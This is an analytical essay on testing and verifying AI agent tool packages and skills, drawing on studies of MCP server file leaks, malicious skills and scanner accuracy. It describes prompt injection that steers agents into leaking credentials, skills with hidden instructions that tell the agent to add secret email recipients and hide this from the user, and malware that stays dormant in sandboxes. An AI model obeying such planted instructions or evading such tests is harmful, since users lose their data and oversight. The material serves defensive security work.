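A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, although the code hasn't changed. Common causes are timing, test order, random numbers and the current date. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) adds network calls and databases to this list, and many tool packages use both.

Even a low failure rate matters in a large set of tests. If 200 tests each fail independently in 1% of runs, they all pass only about 13% of the time. Rare failures can also be hard to reproduce. In its evaluation on tests from Uber, *FlakyGuard* (2025) ran each flaky test 1,000 times to capture a failing run.

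As with model-driven calls, the registry should repeat a failed test and publish the count. Just repeating a test until it passes may hide a real fault that appears only occasionally, like the negative numbers from NumPy.

### Tools that work but are unsafe

A tool can return correct answers on every ordinary input and still do harm on other inputs. *My Credentials, Please* looks for MCP tools that can open files beyond those their job requires. An attacker can exploit such a tool without controlling the package. Text in an email or web page that the agent reads may cause the model to call a harmless-looking tool with a path the attacker chose, and the server normally has the user's permission to open the file.

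The researchers started from 21,097 listings in nine registries. They could classify 4,806 servers, of which 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though their main purpose was something else. This is only a rough signal because many servers have good reasons to save data. A model then searched the source code for paths that reached file operations without a sound check, and the researchers selected candidates to run.

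For each candidate, the system inferred which folders the tool needed, using its description, schema, launch settings and source code. It placed a fake credential outside those folders and a harmless file inside them, then made three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, call the tool with a path to the fake credential. The credential must appear in the reply.
2. In a sandbox that allows only the inferred folders, call the tool on the harmless file. The call must succeed.
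3. In the same sandbox, repeat the first call. The credential must not appear.

The first test shows that the leak is real, the second shows that the tool still works normally under the restrictions, and the third shows that the restrictions stop the leak. The study confirmed 150 cases, 136 by an exact match with the planted credential and the rest by other evidence, such as a changed file. A plain path was enough in 144 cases, while the other six needed a valid document or image file containing the path. In 38 cases, the code checked the path but failed to stop the attack.

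Each case pairs a tool with a set of permitted folders, so the cases don't show what share of servers is vulnerable. The researchers also didn't measure how accurately their system inferred those folders. If the inferred set was too narrow, the system may have counted some legitimate access as a leak. It could also miss leaks that never appear in a reply.

Two cases involved Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents work with code repositories. In the first, the `git_add` tool, which prepares files to be saved in a repository's history, didn't check that the files were inside the repository. An agent could add a private key from elsewhere on the disk and then call `git_diff_staged` to read it. In the second, `git_init` could turn any writable folder into a repository, including the one that holds the user's SSH keys. Later calls could then read the keys because they were inside a repository.

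Anthropic has fixed the first flaw and removed `git_init`. Ordinary unit tests could have passed for all three tools, because each worked as described.

### Testing what a tool must refuse

`csv-summary` has a similar flaw. Its `describe` tool returns the first line of any text file it can open, split at the commas. Git can store logins in a plain text file called `.git-credentials`, and if given that file, `describe` would return the first login as a column name. Pandas accepts web addresses as well as file paths, so the tool can also open a network connection, although the manifest declares `network: none`. The smoke test revealed neither problem because its script supplied only a local sample file.

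A test of refusal passes only if the tool rejects the request. Assume that the developer limits both tools to files in `/data` and makes them raise an error for anything else. The tests could be:

```python
import pytest
from csv_summary.tools import describe

@pytest.mark.parametrize("path", [
    "/home/tester/.git-credentials",          # outside the folder
    "/data/../home/tester/.git-credentials",  # climbs out of it
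    "/data-private/sales.csv",                # similar name
    "/data/link.csv",                         # link to a file outside
    "https://example.com/sales.csv",          # not a local file
])
def test_describe_refuses(path):
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError, match="outside the permitted folder"):
        describe(path)
```

The third path catches a mistake that *My Credentials, Please* describes in a widely used file server. The server checked only whether a path began with the name of the permitted folder, so permitting `/data` also permitted `/data-private`.

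The credentials file should contain a decoy, and the test account must be able to read the file. If it can't, the operating system may block the access, and the tester could mistake this for a refusal by the tool. The `match` setting helps prevent this mistake by requiring the tool's own message. The registry also needs a test in which `describe` succeeds on a file inside `/data`, since a tool that refused everything would pass all five tests above.

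For tools that write or delete files, the tester has to check both the reply and the state of the files afterwards. In the study, one server wrote a file outside its storage folder, which the reply might not reveal. Some tests also need several calls in a row. Testing `git_add` alone wouldn't expose the `git_init` flaw, because by the time `git_add` runs, the keys are already inside a repository.

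The same approach works beyond files. Tests can check that a database tool in read-only mode refuses to delete a table, and that an email tool restricted to company addresses rejects any other recipient. Such tests matter because a setting may have no effect. The faults Owotogbe and colleagues studied include parameters that a server accepts but doesn't enforce.

Somebody has to decide what each tool should refuse. The manifest of `csv-summary` lists only `files: read`, which covers every file on the machine. *My Credentials, Please* suggests adding a field to each MCP tool's definition that lists the folders it may read or write. A registry could derive many refusal tests from such a field automatically. Until the field exists, the registry can ask the publisher for the limits or propose its own and publish them with the result.

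A tool's refusal protects a file only if the agent has no other way to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a Kubernetes server whose built-in safety checks have no effect if the agent instead runs `kubectl`, Kubernetes' own command-line program.

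## Malicious packages that pass the tests

Refusal tests catch tools written in good faith that an outsider could misuse. They offer little protection against a malicious package author, who can write tools that refuse every request they should but still steal data some other way.

A harmful package can also do its advertised job. For example, the version of `csv-summary` that tried to upload the user's cloud keys still gave correct replies, so it could pass all four tests.

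Real attackers do this too. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a near copy of a legitimate skill for presentations. The copy had 487 lines instead of 484, and the extra lines were instructions to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file to an outside server. The copy and the original would probably have given the same results in tests of the skill's advertised job. Another skill handled email but included an instruction to add a hidden recipient. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the intended recipient got the message.

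### Behaviour that depends on conditions

A program may act differently depending on the date, the machine, the input or content it fetches from the internet. Most programs that do this are harmless. For example, a calendar tool has to check the date, and an installer has to choose the right files for the operating system.

Malicious code can pass tests if it runs only under conditions that the tests don't reproduce. A registry may run a package for a minute on one day, while users keep it for months. A sandbox lacks the files, accounts and history of a real user's machine, and a program can detect the difference. The harmful code may run only on an input that the tester never tries. The package's digest doesn't cover a web page that the package reads each time it runs, so whoever controls that page can change what the package does after approval without releasing a new version.

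Remote content is especially hard to test in a sandbox with no network access. A package that has to download its harmful part can't run that part there, and the log shows only a failed connection.

Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of the 157 skills they confirmed as malicious. Undocumented network addresses made up 47.2% of these hidden features, and conditional triggers made up 18.4%. One skill downloaded a second program only on certain machines and at certain hours. Conditional attacks may well be undercounted, because the researchers confirmed skills as malicious from their behaviour in a sandbox and would have missed any that behaved harmlessly there.

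### Harmful instructions in text

Import tests, unit tests and scripted smoke tests run a package's code without showing its text to a model, so an instruction in a tool description or a skill's `SKILL.md` has no effect during these tests. The author of `csv-summary` could add a sentence to a tool description telling the model to do something the user never requested, without changing the result of any of the four tests.

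Liu and colleagues counted 632 separate security problems in the 157 malicious skills. `SKILL.md` files contained 532 of them (84.2%), and program files contained 8.5%. Many of the problems in `SKILL.md` were commands for the agent to run, such as one that downloads and starts a script. Attacks that work through instructions to the model made up a smaller share, 33.1% of the total. The 84.2% and 33.1% figures both depend heavily on one publisher, whose near-identical skills contained 370 of the 632 problems.

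Some of the instructions were meant to keep the user from noticing. The email skill included instructions not to ask for permission or mention the hidden recipient, and another skill included an instruction not to use the agent's tool for asking the user questions. Even if a tester gives such text to an agent in a sandbox, the result depends on which model the agent uses, since one model may follow an instruction that another refuses.

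### What undecidability rules out

No program can identify every malicious program without error. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) presented early results of this kind and showed that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

A version of the argument applies to tool packages. No checker can accept every program, always finish, and always report correctly whether the program will ever do harm. An attacker could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the answer is "harmless", and exits without doing harm if the answer is "harmful", so either answer would be wrong.

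Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) lists both results among the limits on security analysis. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, lists detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger as an undecidable problem.

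These results rule out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. A registry can relax any of those requirements. For example, it could reject every package unless it can prove that the package stays offline. This would block all packages that upload data, but it would also block every weather tool, because those need the network too. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* warns that an analysis this cautious can produce so many false alarms that developers miss the real flaw.

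Someone may be able to prove that a particular short function never opens a connection, even though no method works for all functions. It is also decidable whether a package contacts an outside address within 60 seconds, with a fixed file, clock and machine, because the registry can run it and check. With no time limit, running the package will eventually show any contact it makes, but no finite wait can prove that a package that hasn't yet made contact never will.

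Detecting programs that unpack and run a hidden payload is undecidable for an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013) showed that the problem becomes decidable under more realistic assumptions about the machine's and the attacker's resources, but a decidable problem may still take far too long to solve in practice.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* describes detecting viruses by their behaviour as an alternative to detecting them by their appearance. It also notes that a virus requests services from the system on the user's behalf, as any other program does. Observers therefore need to know which requests the program has to make to do its job.

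It is sometimes possible to prevent harm without predicting it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program as it runs. A monitor that blocks every outgoing connection from `csv-summary` works whatever the date or input, as long as it also runs on the user's machine.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, accepts the theoretical limits and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice. That seems right for registries, which run out of time and test inputs long before those limits become the main obstacle.

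### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues collected skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched for malicious ones in three stages.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | – |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Triggered a run-time indicator | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed by manual review | 157 | 20.6% |

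In the first stage, a program searched the code and text for 14 patterns, such as code that collects passwords or runs a downloaded script. A language model also read each skill's instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent.

The researchers then ran all 4,287 candidates in Docker containers with 2 GB of memory and a 60-second limit. The containers held decoy credentials and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. Some runs used the entry points in the skill's documentation, while others used inputs that a model wrote from the skill's description. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs.

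A skill went to manual review if it sent out a decoy key, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked and ran hidden code, or unexpectedly used administrator rights. Two of the researchers independently read the logs and the code and compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered it at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 skills they didn't confirm were harmless tools that normally do things that look suspicious, such as password managers and security testing programs.

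The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. This supports the verdicts, although the maintainers had the researchers' evidence when they decided.

Liu and colleagues warn that 60 seconds is too short to catch delayed attacks, and that malware may detect a Docker container and stay inactive. Other attacks may need a production system or an action by the user. The patterns could also miss new techniques, and skills that matched none of them never reached this stage. The sample covers two public registries in a single month, and 85 of the 157 confirmed skills came from one publisher.

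### What the 99.6% precision figure measures

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their full method, meaning that 99.6% of the skills it flagged were malicious. Of the skills that triggered a run-time indicator, only 20.6% were malicious.

The higher figure comes from a separate evaluation on 300 skills. The researchers drew 150 malicious skills from the 157 they had already confirmed, and 150 benign ones from the 94,093 that had matched no suspicious pattern. They checked the benign skills by hand and replaced 12 they disagreed about.

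Both halves therefore consist largely of clear cases. The evaluation leaves out the 605 harmless or unconfirmed skills that had triggered an indicator, which are the most likely source of false alarms. It also can't measure how many attacks the method misses, because every malicious skill in the set was one the method had already caught.

The reported error count doesn't quite match the reported precision either. The researchers split the 300 skills into five parts and report an average of 0.6 false positives per part, or three in total. With at most 150 correct detections, precision can be no higher than 98.0%.

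The 20.6% is the more useful figure for a registry that plans to reject packages automatically. If the registry rejected every skill that triggered one of these indicators, about four in five rejections would be of skills that the reviewers didn't confirm as malicious.

### Testing detectors on known attacks

To measure what a detector misses, researchers need skills they know to be malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 of them, along with 4,000 popular skills treated as benign. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners.

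A language model generated each of the other 3,214 by combining a known kind of attack with the outward appearance of a legitimate skill. A coding agent then ran each skill in a Docker sandbox for up to 360 seconds, in response to a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. The skill entered the collection only if the logs or the agent's output contained a predefined sign of the attack, or if a second model judged with enough confidence that the attack had occurred. Rejected skills went back for revision up to three times.

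This process confirmed 85.6% of 3,757 candidates. The rate was 94.5% for attacks in code, 91.9% for attacks that combined code and text, and 75.8% for attacks in text alone. A skill also counted as confirmed if the agent recognised the harmful instruction and refused it, so 75.8% isn't the share of text attacks that succeeded.

Guo and colleagues then tried 12 scanner configurations, most of which inspect a skill's files without running it. Sentry's scanner with a language model found the most malicious skills, 98.4%, but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged only four benign skills but found just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

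In the paper's detailed results, the best scanner's detection rate is 98.4% overall and 97.6% for attacks in text. The abstract contradicts this. There, 98.4% is the rate for attacks in code, and the scanner's performance is described as one that "collapses" on attacks in text. Several other scanners do have trouble with attacks in text. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for example, found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in text.

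The 703 skills from public sources were much less varied than the generated ones. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The harmful program is then outside the package, so calls to the package's own functions wouldn't run it. VirusTotal flagged 87.9% of the 703, mainly because it detected this one kind of attack well.

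In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested whether running a skill helps a model judge whether it is malicious. They tuned their detector on 560 skills and tested it on another 140, of which 80 were malicious. First, a program searched each skill for known suspicious patterns. Then Claude Opus 4.8 used the skill in a sandbox for up to 300 seconds, with instructions to record harmful actions instead of carrying them out. Finally, a group of AI agents weighed the evidence and decided whether the skill was malicious.

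The researchers repeated the final step with different evidence:

| Evidence available to the agents | Malicious skills detected (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox evidence helped most, but it included Claude's notes on instructions it had refused. Some of the gain may therefore have come from Claude reading the skill rather than from observed behaviour.

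One false alarm involved a research tool that used an access key and had a standard installation command in its documentation. The sandbox evidence scored below the threshold for malware, but the agents misread it in the final step and called the tool malicious.

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 75 to 92% for the detection rate of 85%, and about 3 to 18% for the false-alarm rate of 8.3%. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from MalSkillBench, which included most of its malicious skills only if their attacks had been observed in a sandbox. This selection probably favours a detector that runs skills.

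### When a run shows nothing bad

The three studies agree that a clean run doesn't show that a skill is safe, and Truong-Le and colleagues state this directly. Their sandbox agent chooses what to try and may choose differently on another run, but they ran each skill only once. They also didn't test skills designed to evade their detector.

In MalSkillBench, a generated skill sometimes showed no attack because the agent had never used it or an error had stopped the script. An attack that exists only in text leaves no trace in the system calls even when it works. In all, 543 candidates failed the check, although the model had written all of them to be malicious. Some were probably broken attacks, so 543 probably overstates how much working malware the sandbox missed.

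Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of their 4,130 unconfirmed candidates to estimate what their sandbox had missed. They reported that 93.2% of these contained dormant triggers, meaning conditions not met during the run. They judged 4.9% to be legitimate security tools and 1.9% to be attacks that needed more than one session.

The paper describes the 93.2% as "dormant malware" in one place and as potential threats in another. If 93.2% of all the unconfirmed candidates were malware, about 4% of the 98,380 skills would be malicious instead of 0.16%. But ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions, and it's hard to establish the purpose of code that never ran. The 0.16% is best treated as a lower bound, and the 4% as a sign of how uncertain the true figure is.

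### Why a pass can raise the probability of malice

Functional tests remove broken packages. If malicious packages break less often than others, they make up a larger share of what remains.

The following calculation is only an illustration, because it mixes two populations. The share of malicious packages, 0.16%, comes from the skills Liu and colleagues studied. The pass rate for all other packages, 48.8%, is the share of npm servers in Afsar's sample that completed a handshake, which is a much weaker requirement than passing all the functional tests. The pass rate for malicious packages, 95%, is an assumption, since none of these studies measured it.

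Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

P(malicious | pass) = (0.0016 × 0.95) / (0.0016 × 0.95 + 0.9984 × 0.488) ≈ 0.0031

So passing the tests almost doubles the probability that a randomly chosen package is malicious, from 0.16% to about 0.31%. In a registry of 100,000 packages, 160 would be malicious, and 152 of those would pass along with about 48,722 others. The probability rises because the tests reject only 5% of the malicious packages but more than half of the others.

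Whether a pass raises or lowers the probability that a package is malicious depends only on which group passes more often. If 90% of ordinary packages passed, the probability after a pass would be 0.17%, barely above the starting point. If attackers were careless and only 30% of their packages passed, a pass would lower it to 0.10%. The size of the risk also depends on the starting share of malicious packages. If that share were 4%, the original pass rates would give a probability of 7.5% after a pass.

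Suppose the registry adds a behavioural check for packages that have passed the functional tests, and that the check's error rates are the same for these packages as for any others. The table starts from the 0.31%.

| Malicious packages caught | Other packages flagged | Malicious share of unflagged packages | Malicious share of flagged packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 0.31% | – |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.27% | 0.7% |
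| 50% | 1% | 0.16% | 13% |
| 85% | 8.3% | 0.05% | 3.1% |
| 85% | 0.27% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.27% | 0.016% | 52% |

The check has to catch about half of the malicious packages to bring the probability back to 0.16%, and about 95% of them to bring it down to 0.016%.

The 85% and 8.3% figures match the results of Truong-Le and colleagues' detector. A clean result from such a check would cut the probability that a package is malicious to about a sixth of its previous value. But the check would also flag about 4,190 packages, of which only 129 would be malicious, so reviewers would have to examine about 32 packages to find each malicious one. If attackers learned to evade the check and it caught only 20% of malicious packages, a clean result would lower the probability only slightly.

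For half of the flagged packages to be malicious, a check that catches 85% of malicious packages could flag only about one in 380 benign ones. A test on 60 benign skills is too small to establish such a low rate. Under the formula for unit tests, even a detector that flagged none of the 60 could have a false-alarm rate as high as 4.9%. To establish the lower rate, the registry would need to test about 1,130 benign packages without a false alarm.

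### What run-time monitoring adds

Many attackers make little effort to hide. Short runs were enough to expose the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and only 15 of those contained disguised code. The count omits malicious skills that escaped detection, but the 157 were real threats in public registries, and removing them protected users.

Monitoring can also settle questions that the source code leaves open, such as whether a package that reads an access key then sends it to an undocumented address. In Liu and colleagues' study, monitoring reduced the number of skills that people had to examine from 4,287 to 762.

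Avoiding detection has drawbacks for attackers. An attack that waits for particular conditions reaches fewer victims and needs extra code that reviewers can find. Concealment can also make an attack less reliable. Guo and colleagues confirmed 89.7% of the text attacks that used the whole skill as cover, but only 62.5% of those that hid the instruction in places such as comments or invisible characters.

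A registry can make malicious behavior even harder to hide by monitoring packages for longer and under varied conditions, as Liu and colleagues recommend. For `csv-summary`, this could mean running it on several dates, under different user accounts and with tables that look like real business data. If the registry keeps those conditions private, an attacker has to guess which ones indicate a test.

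## How verification differs from scanning, code review and curation

There are other ways to check a package besides running it. A registry can scan it by having a program search the code and text for suspicious patterns. A person or a model can review the source code. The registry can also curate, which means selecting packages and vouching for them. It can sign a package so that users can check who approved the files and whether anyone has changed them since.

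Registries use "verified" for quite different combinations of these checks. When NVIDIA introduced its verified agent skills, it defined the word as "cataloged, scanned, signed, and documented with a skill card", none of which involves running the skill.

In the table, the answerable person or organisation is the one a user could reasonably ask to explain a mistake, whether or not they are legally liable. The costs are approximate.

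| Method | Question | Evidence | Who is answerable | Cost per package | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did these bytes behave as expected in this run? | Test results and sandbox logs | The registry that ran the tests | Seconds to minutes of computing, and far more if staff write unit tests | Passing a package that fails or does harm only under untested conditions |
| Scanning | Do the code and text match known warning signs? | Alerts, often with a file and line number | Whoever chose the rules and the threshold | Seconds of computing, plus the time to read the alerts | Flagging harmless code, or missing a reworded attack |
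| Code review | Does the source do what it should and nothing else? | Comments and an approval | The reviewer | Minutes to days of skilled work | Missing a detail, or never opening the dependencies |
| Curation | Will this organisation stand behind the package? | A catalogue entry, sometimes with reasons | The curator | A review, then upkeep for as long as the entry stays | Trusting a reputation, or keeping an outdated entry |
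| Signing | Who approved these bytes, and are they unchanged? | A signature and a certificate | The holder of the signing key | Almost nothing, apart from protecting the key | Users taking a valid signature for a safety check |

### One package, different verdicts

Version 1.1.0 of `csv-summary` installs, loads and passes the unit test on 2, 4 and 6, even though it wrongly counts blank cells as zero. A scanner is unlikely to flag it, because `fillna(0)` is an ordinary pandas call. A reviewer who knows the rule for blanks would probably notice the mistake within a minute, since the function has only two lines, but one who doesn't may well approve it.

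Running a package is a better way to detect missing components than reviewing or scanning its code. If the manifest omits pandas, a reviewer and a scanner may both miss the omission, but the import test fails in a clean environment.

For the version that steals cloud keys, a scanner that traces data through the code can report that an environment variable's value reaches a function that sends data over the network. The author could hide this by encoding the sending code as text and decoding it at run time. The scanner might then miss the theft, but a sandbox that logs connections would still record the attempt. If the author also made that code run only on Fridays, a sandbox test on a Tuesday would show nothing. A reviewer would then have the best chance of catching the theft, because averaging columns doesn't obviously require checking the day of the week.

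Sandbox testing has an advantage over code review when a package has dependencies. A reviewer can read all of `csv-summary` in a few minutes, but hardly anyone would read pandas to check one small package. The sandbox runs whatever parts of pandas the test calls need.

Harmless packages can also fail scans and signature checks. A scanner might flag version 1.0.0 because its README shows a command for deleting temporary files. A signature check would reject a copy with a corrected spelling mistake, even though both of its tools would work as before. The same check would accept a signed copy of version 1.1.0, even though that version returns the wrong average.

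### How many scanner alerts are right

For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) built MCPZoo, a collection of MCP servers for studying scanners on a large scale. Most of the work was getting the servers to run. AI agents worked out what environment each server needed, built and started it, diagnosed any failure, repaired the setup and tried again. The researchers then checked the servers with real protocol requests. The collection contains 64,611 unique servers, and more than 37,288 servers run well enough for testing.

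This isn't comparable with Afsar's start rate, which involved no repairs. Repair makes sense for research, where the aim is to observe as many servers as possible. A registry that repaired a package and then marked it as verified would mislead users, who would install the unrepaired version.

Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were true positives. The scanners also gave conflicting results.

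Even without the manual check, a warning on 96.89% of servers would carry very little information. By Bayes' rule:

P(risky | flagged) = P(flagged | risky) × P(risky) / 0.9689 ≤ P(risky) / 0.9689

A flag therefore multiplies the probability that a server is risky by at most 1.03. If 20% of all servers were risky, at most 20.6% of flagged servers would be.

One server can have many alerts, so this doesn't mean that half of the flagged servers are safe. If a server had five independent alerts, each with a 45% chance of being right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was right. A sample of alerts also doesn't show what the scanners missed.

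Some scanners do better. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which locates the code behind each tool and gives a model the relevant parts instead of the whole repository. SCAN-MCP reported 150 findings on a random sample of 100 servers, and manual validation confirmed 124 of them (82.67%, 95% confidence interval about 76 to 88%). The two studies used different samples and defined a finding differently, so the gap between "fewer than half" and 83% is only a rough guide to the improvement.

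A second model can also reject most of what the first one reports. *Hunt Them All*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, describes an agent based on Google's Gemini that reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in the source code of MCP servers. A second agent using the same model removed obvious hallucinations and kept just over 15,000 findings, or about 85%. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined a random sample of 2,287 of these and accepted only 438 (19%). Claude may have wrongly rejected some of the others, but Gemini's check of its own findings was evidently a weak filter.

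A scanner that reads only the tool list has even less information. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner, using its offline rules, on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the others, so it did no better than guessing. It missed reworded instructions and couldn't detect a change to a tool's code that left its description unchanged.

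The study also tried a program that applies fixed rules to system calls. It flagged every session, including those that had not been tampered with, because its default rules suit ordinary servers and the normal behaviour of Claude's command-line program triggered them.

### A small trial of NVIDIA's scanner

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe what such alerts look like in daily use. At Workloft, they ran SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, using only its fixed rules and not the optional language model. The trial is too small to measure a scanner's accuracy, but they read every serious alert.

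The scanner produced 276 high or critical alerts, not counting 5,174 from a single rule that fired on npm packages bundled with two plugins. None pointed to anything malicious. Seven were accurate, including some about settings that Workloft keeps broad on purpose. The other 269 were false alarms, many of them from documentation and test data. Some skills included "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it, and the scanner flagged the warning. It also flagged Workloft's own security programs for containing the credential patterns that they block.

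Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills. Blocking every skill with a high or critical alert stopped nine of them. With only ten skills, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The one that got through was a JavaScript file that sent environment variables to a remote server. SkillSpector doesn't trace data through JavaScript, so it rated the file medium.

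SkillSpector's default verdict would have passed four of the ten, probably because of how it calculates risk scores. According to the scanner's README, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a high-severity issue adds 25 points, with a multiplier of 1.3 for executable scripts. The advice not to install applies only above 50 points, so a skill with a single high-severity issue scores 25 or 32.5 and gets only a caution. Alfred and Bob's stricter rule avoids this but would have blocked 41 of their 107 harmless items. They treat a block as a reason for a person to review the item, which seems the only workable policy at that false-positive rate.

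The README gives the scanner's precision as about 87% with the language model switched on, but doesn't describe the test behind that figure. Workloft scanned one skill in about 3.5 seconds and the full set in just over five minutes. At one minute per alert, a person would need more than four and a half hours to read all 276 alerts.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Scanners raise many false alarms because they don't account for what a package is supposed to do. Reading a password is normal for a password manager but alarming for a CSV tool. Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) is meant to solve this by comparing a skill's behaviour with its declaration. *Trust No Skill*, a post by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security software company Palo Alto Networks, introduces the method to a general audience and advertises the company's products. The research paper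 behind the post, *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), gives the details.

BIV uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file, sending data over the network or overriding the agent's instructions. It sorts each skill's capabilities into two sets:

1. The declared set, D, comes from the metadata. A program reads the structured fields and a model reads the descriptions. The model has to quote the passage behind each capability it reports.
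2. The actual set, A, comes from the code and instructions. Programs analyse the code, and for Python they trace data from sources such as environment variables to destinations such as network requests. A model reads the instructions.

Capabilities in A but not D are undeclared, and those in D but not A are unused. BIV also records chains of steps that may each be harmless alone, such as reading a file, encoding its contents and sending them. Despite its name, BIV is a form of scanning, because it runs none of the skill's code.

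For `csv-summary` 1.0.0, the method would find only file reading in both sets. The version that steals keys would have two undeclared capabilities, reading credentials and sending data. Version 1.1.0 would have no mismatch, because a wrong average needs no extra capability. BIV might also miss that `describe` accepts web addresses, since the function's code contains only a call to `read_csv`.

An attacker can sometimes avoid a mismatch by declaring the capability. A "backup" skill whose declaration includes uploading files still matches that declaration if it sends them to a thief. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data tracing records the type of destination but not its address, so it cannot distinguish a skill's own service from any other host.

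They ran BIV on 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 mismatches. They report that 80.0% of the skills had at least one, counting skills with the same name only once and excluding mismatches that fitted none of their categories. Without those restrictions, the share is 91.0%. As with the scanners in the MCPZoo study, an alert gives little information when nearly every skill has one.

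The researchers therefore tried to separate carelessness from malice. Fixed rules classified 45.9% of the categorized mismatches, and a model classified the rest, considering all of a skill's mismatches together. Of the 163,754 labelled mismatches, 81.1% were classified as oversights and 18.9% as adversarial. The oversights include 8,004 mismatches that the classifier couldn't assign to either group. The adversarial share varied widely by type of capability. It was 96% for undeclared instruction-level threats but only 10% for undeclared file operations.

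BIV classed 8.8% of skills as malicious, while Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% as malicious in two other registries. The registries differ, and so does the standard of proof, because BIV's labels are only a classifier's predictions. Wu and colleagues had people check some of the extracted capabilities but not the intent labels, so the 8.8% is best read as the share of skills that need review.

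### How well BIV detects malicious skills

On a set of 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, BIV detected 93% of the malicious ones and flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Cisco's rule-based skill scanner detected 35% and flagged 18.1%. A single security audit by Claude Opus 4.6 detected 69% and flagged 0.6%.

BIV's 93% comes mainly from 360 attacks that the researchers generated with published methods. Only 44 of the malicious skills came from real attackers. BIV found 28 of those (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49 to 76%), and the single audit found 14. BIV uses the same Claude model as the single audit, so the extra detections came from the structured evidence and from a rule that overrides the model when that evidence is serious enough. In one case, the model classified a skill as safe even though it hid code that gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and the override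 flagged it.

The 44 real attacks appeared alongside 410 harmless skills. BIV flagged 10 of the harmless skills, and its precision, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, was 74%. In a registry where only 0.16% of skills are malicious, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 4%, or one in 25.

A registry could combine BIV with a sandbox check like Truong-Le and colleagues' detector, which caught 85% of malicious skills and flagged 8.3% of harmless ones. If the two made their errors independently, together they would miss only about 5% of malicious skills but flag about 10% of harmless ones. That assumption is optimistic. In the worst case, BIV would catch nothing that the sandbox check had missed, and the pair would still miss 15%. An attacker could evade both checks by disguising the code, which BIV can't analyse well, and making it run only under conditions the sandbox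 doesn't trigger. Unit 42 warns that BIV isn't robust against an attacker who has read the paper.

### NVIDIA's pipeline, stage by stage

NVIDIA has since added live tests to its process. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes five stages, each with its own question and evidence, so a good result at one stage can't replace a result at another.

In the first stage, which deals with safety, a program called SkillEvaluator checks the skill's format and licence, looks for personal data and deceptive characters, and then runs the SkillSpector scan. The scan produces a report, and a skill can fail outright. The skill's author has to fix high-risk findings or record why NVIDIA should accept them. The scan skips some of the skill's folders, including its evaluation files.

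The second stage compares the skill with those already in the catalogue and produces a report on any overlap. When two skills do the same job, an agent has to choose between them from their descriptions, though the overlap isn't a security problem in itself.

In the third stage, agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, once with the skill and once without it. SkillEvaluator scores both conditions and writes the results to `BENCHMARK.md`. The difference between the scores measures the skill's contribution. NVIDIA points out that a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse, and considers a skill not ready if it brings no improvement.

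This comparison is more demanding than the four tests, because even a correct tool adds little if the agent can already do the task. An agent that can write Python may average a column perfectly well without `csv-summary`. Version 1.1.0 could score below zero, because the agent alone would probably answer 20 for the column with a blank, and the tool would lead it to answer 15. That happens only if the tasks include a blank cell and the expected answer is right. The skill's author supplies the tasks, so a misunderstanding about blanks could affect both the code and the evaluation.

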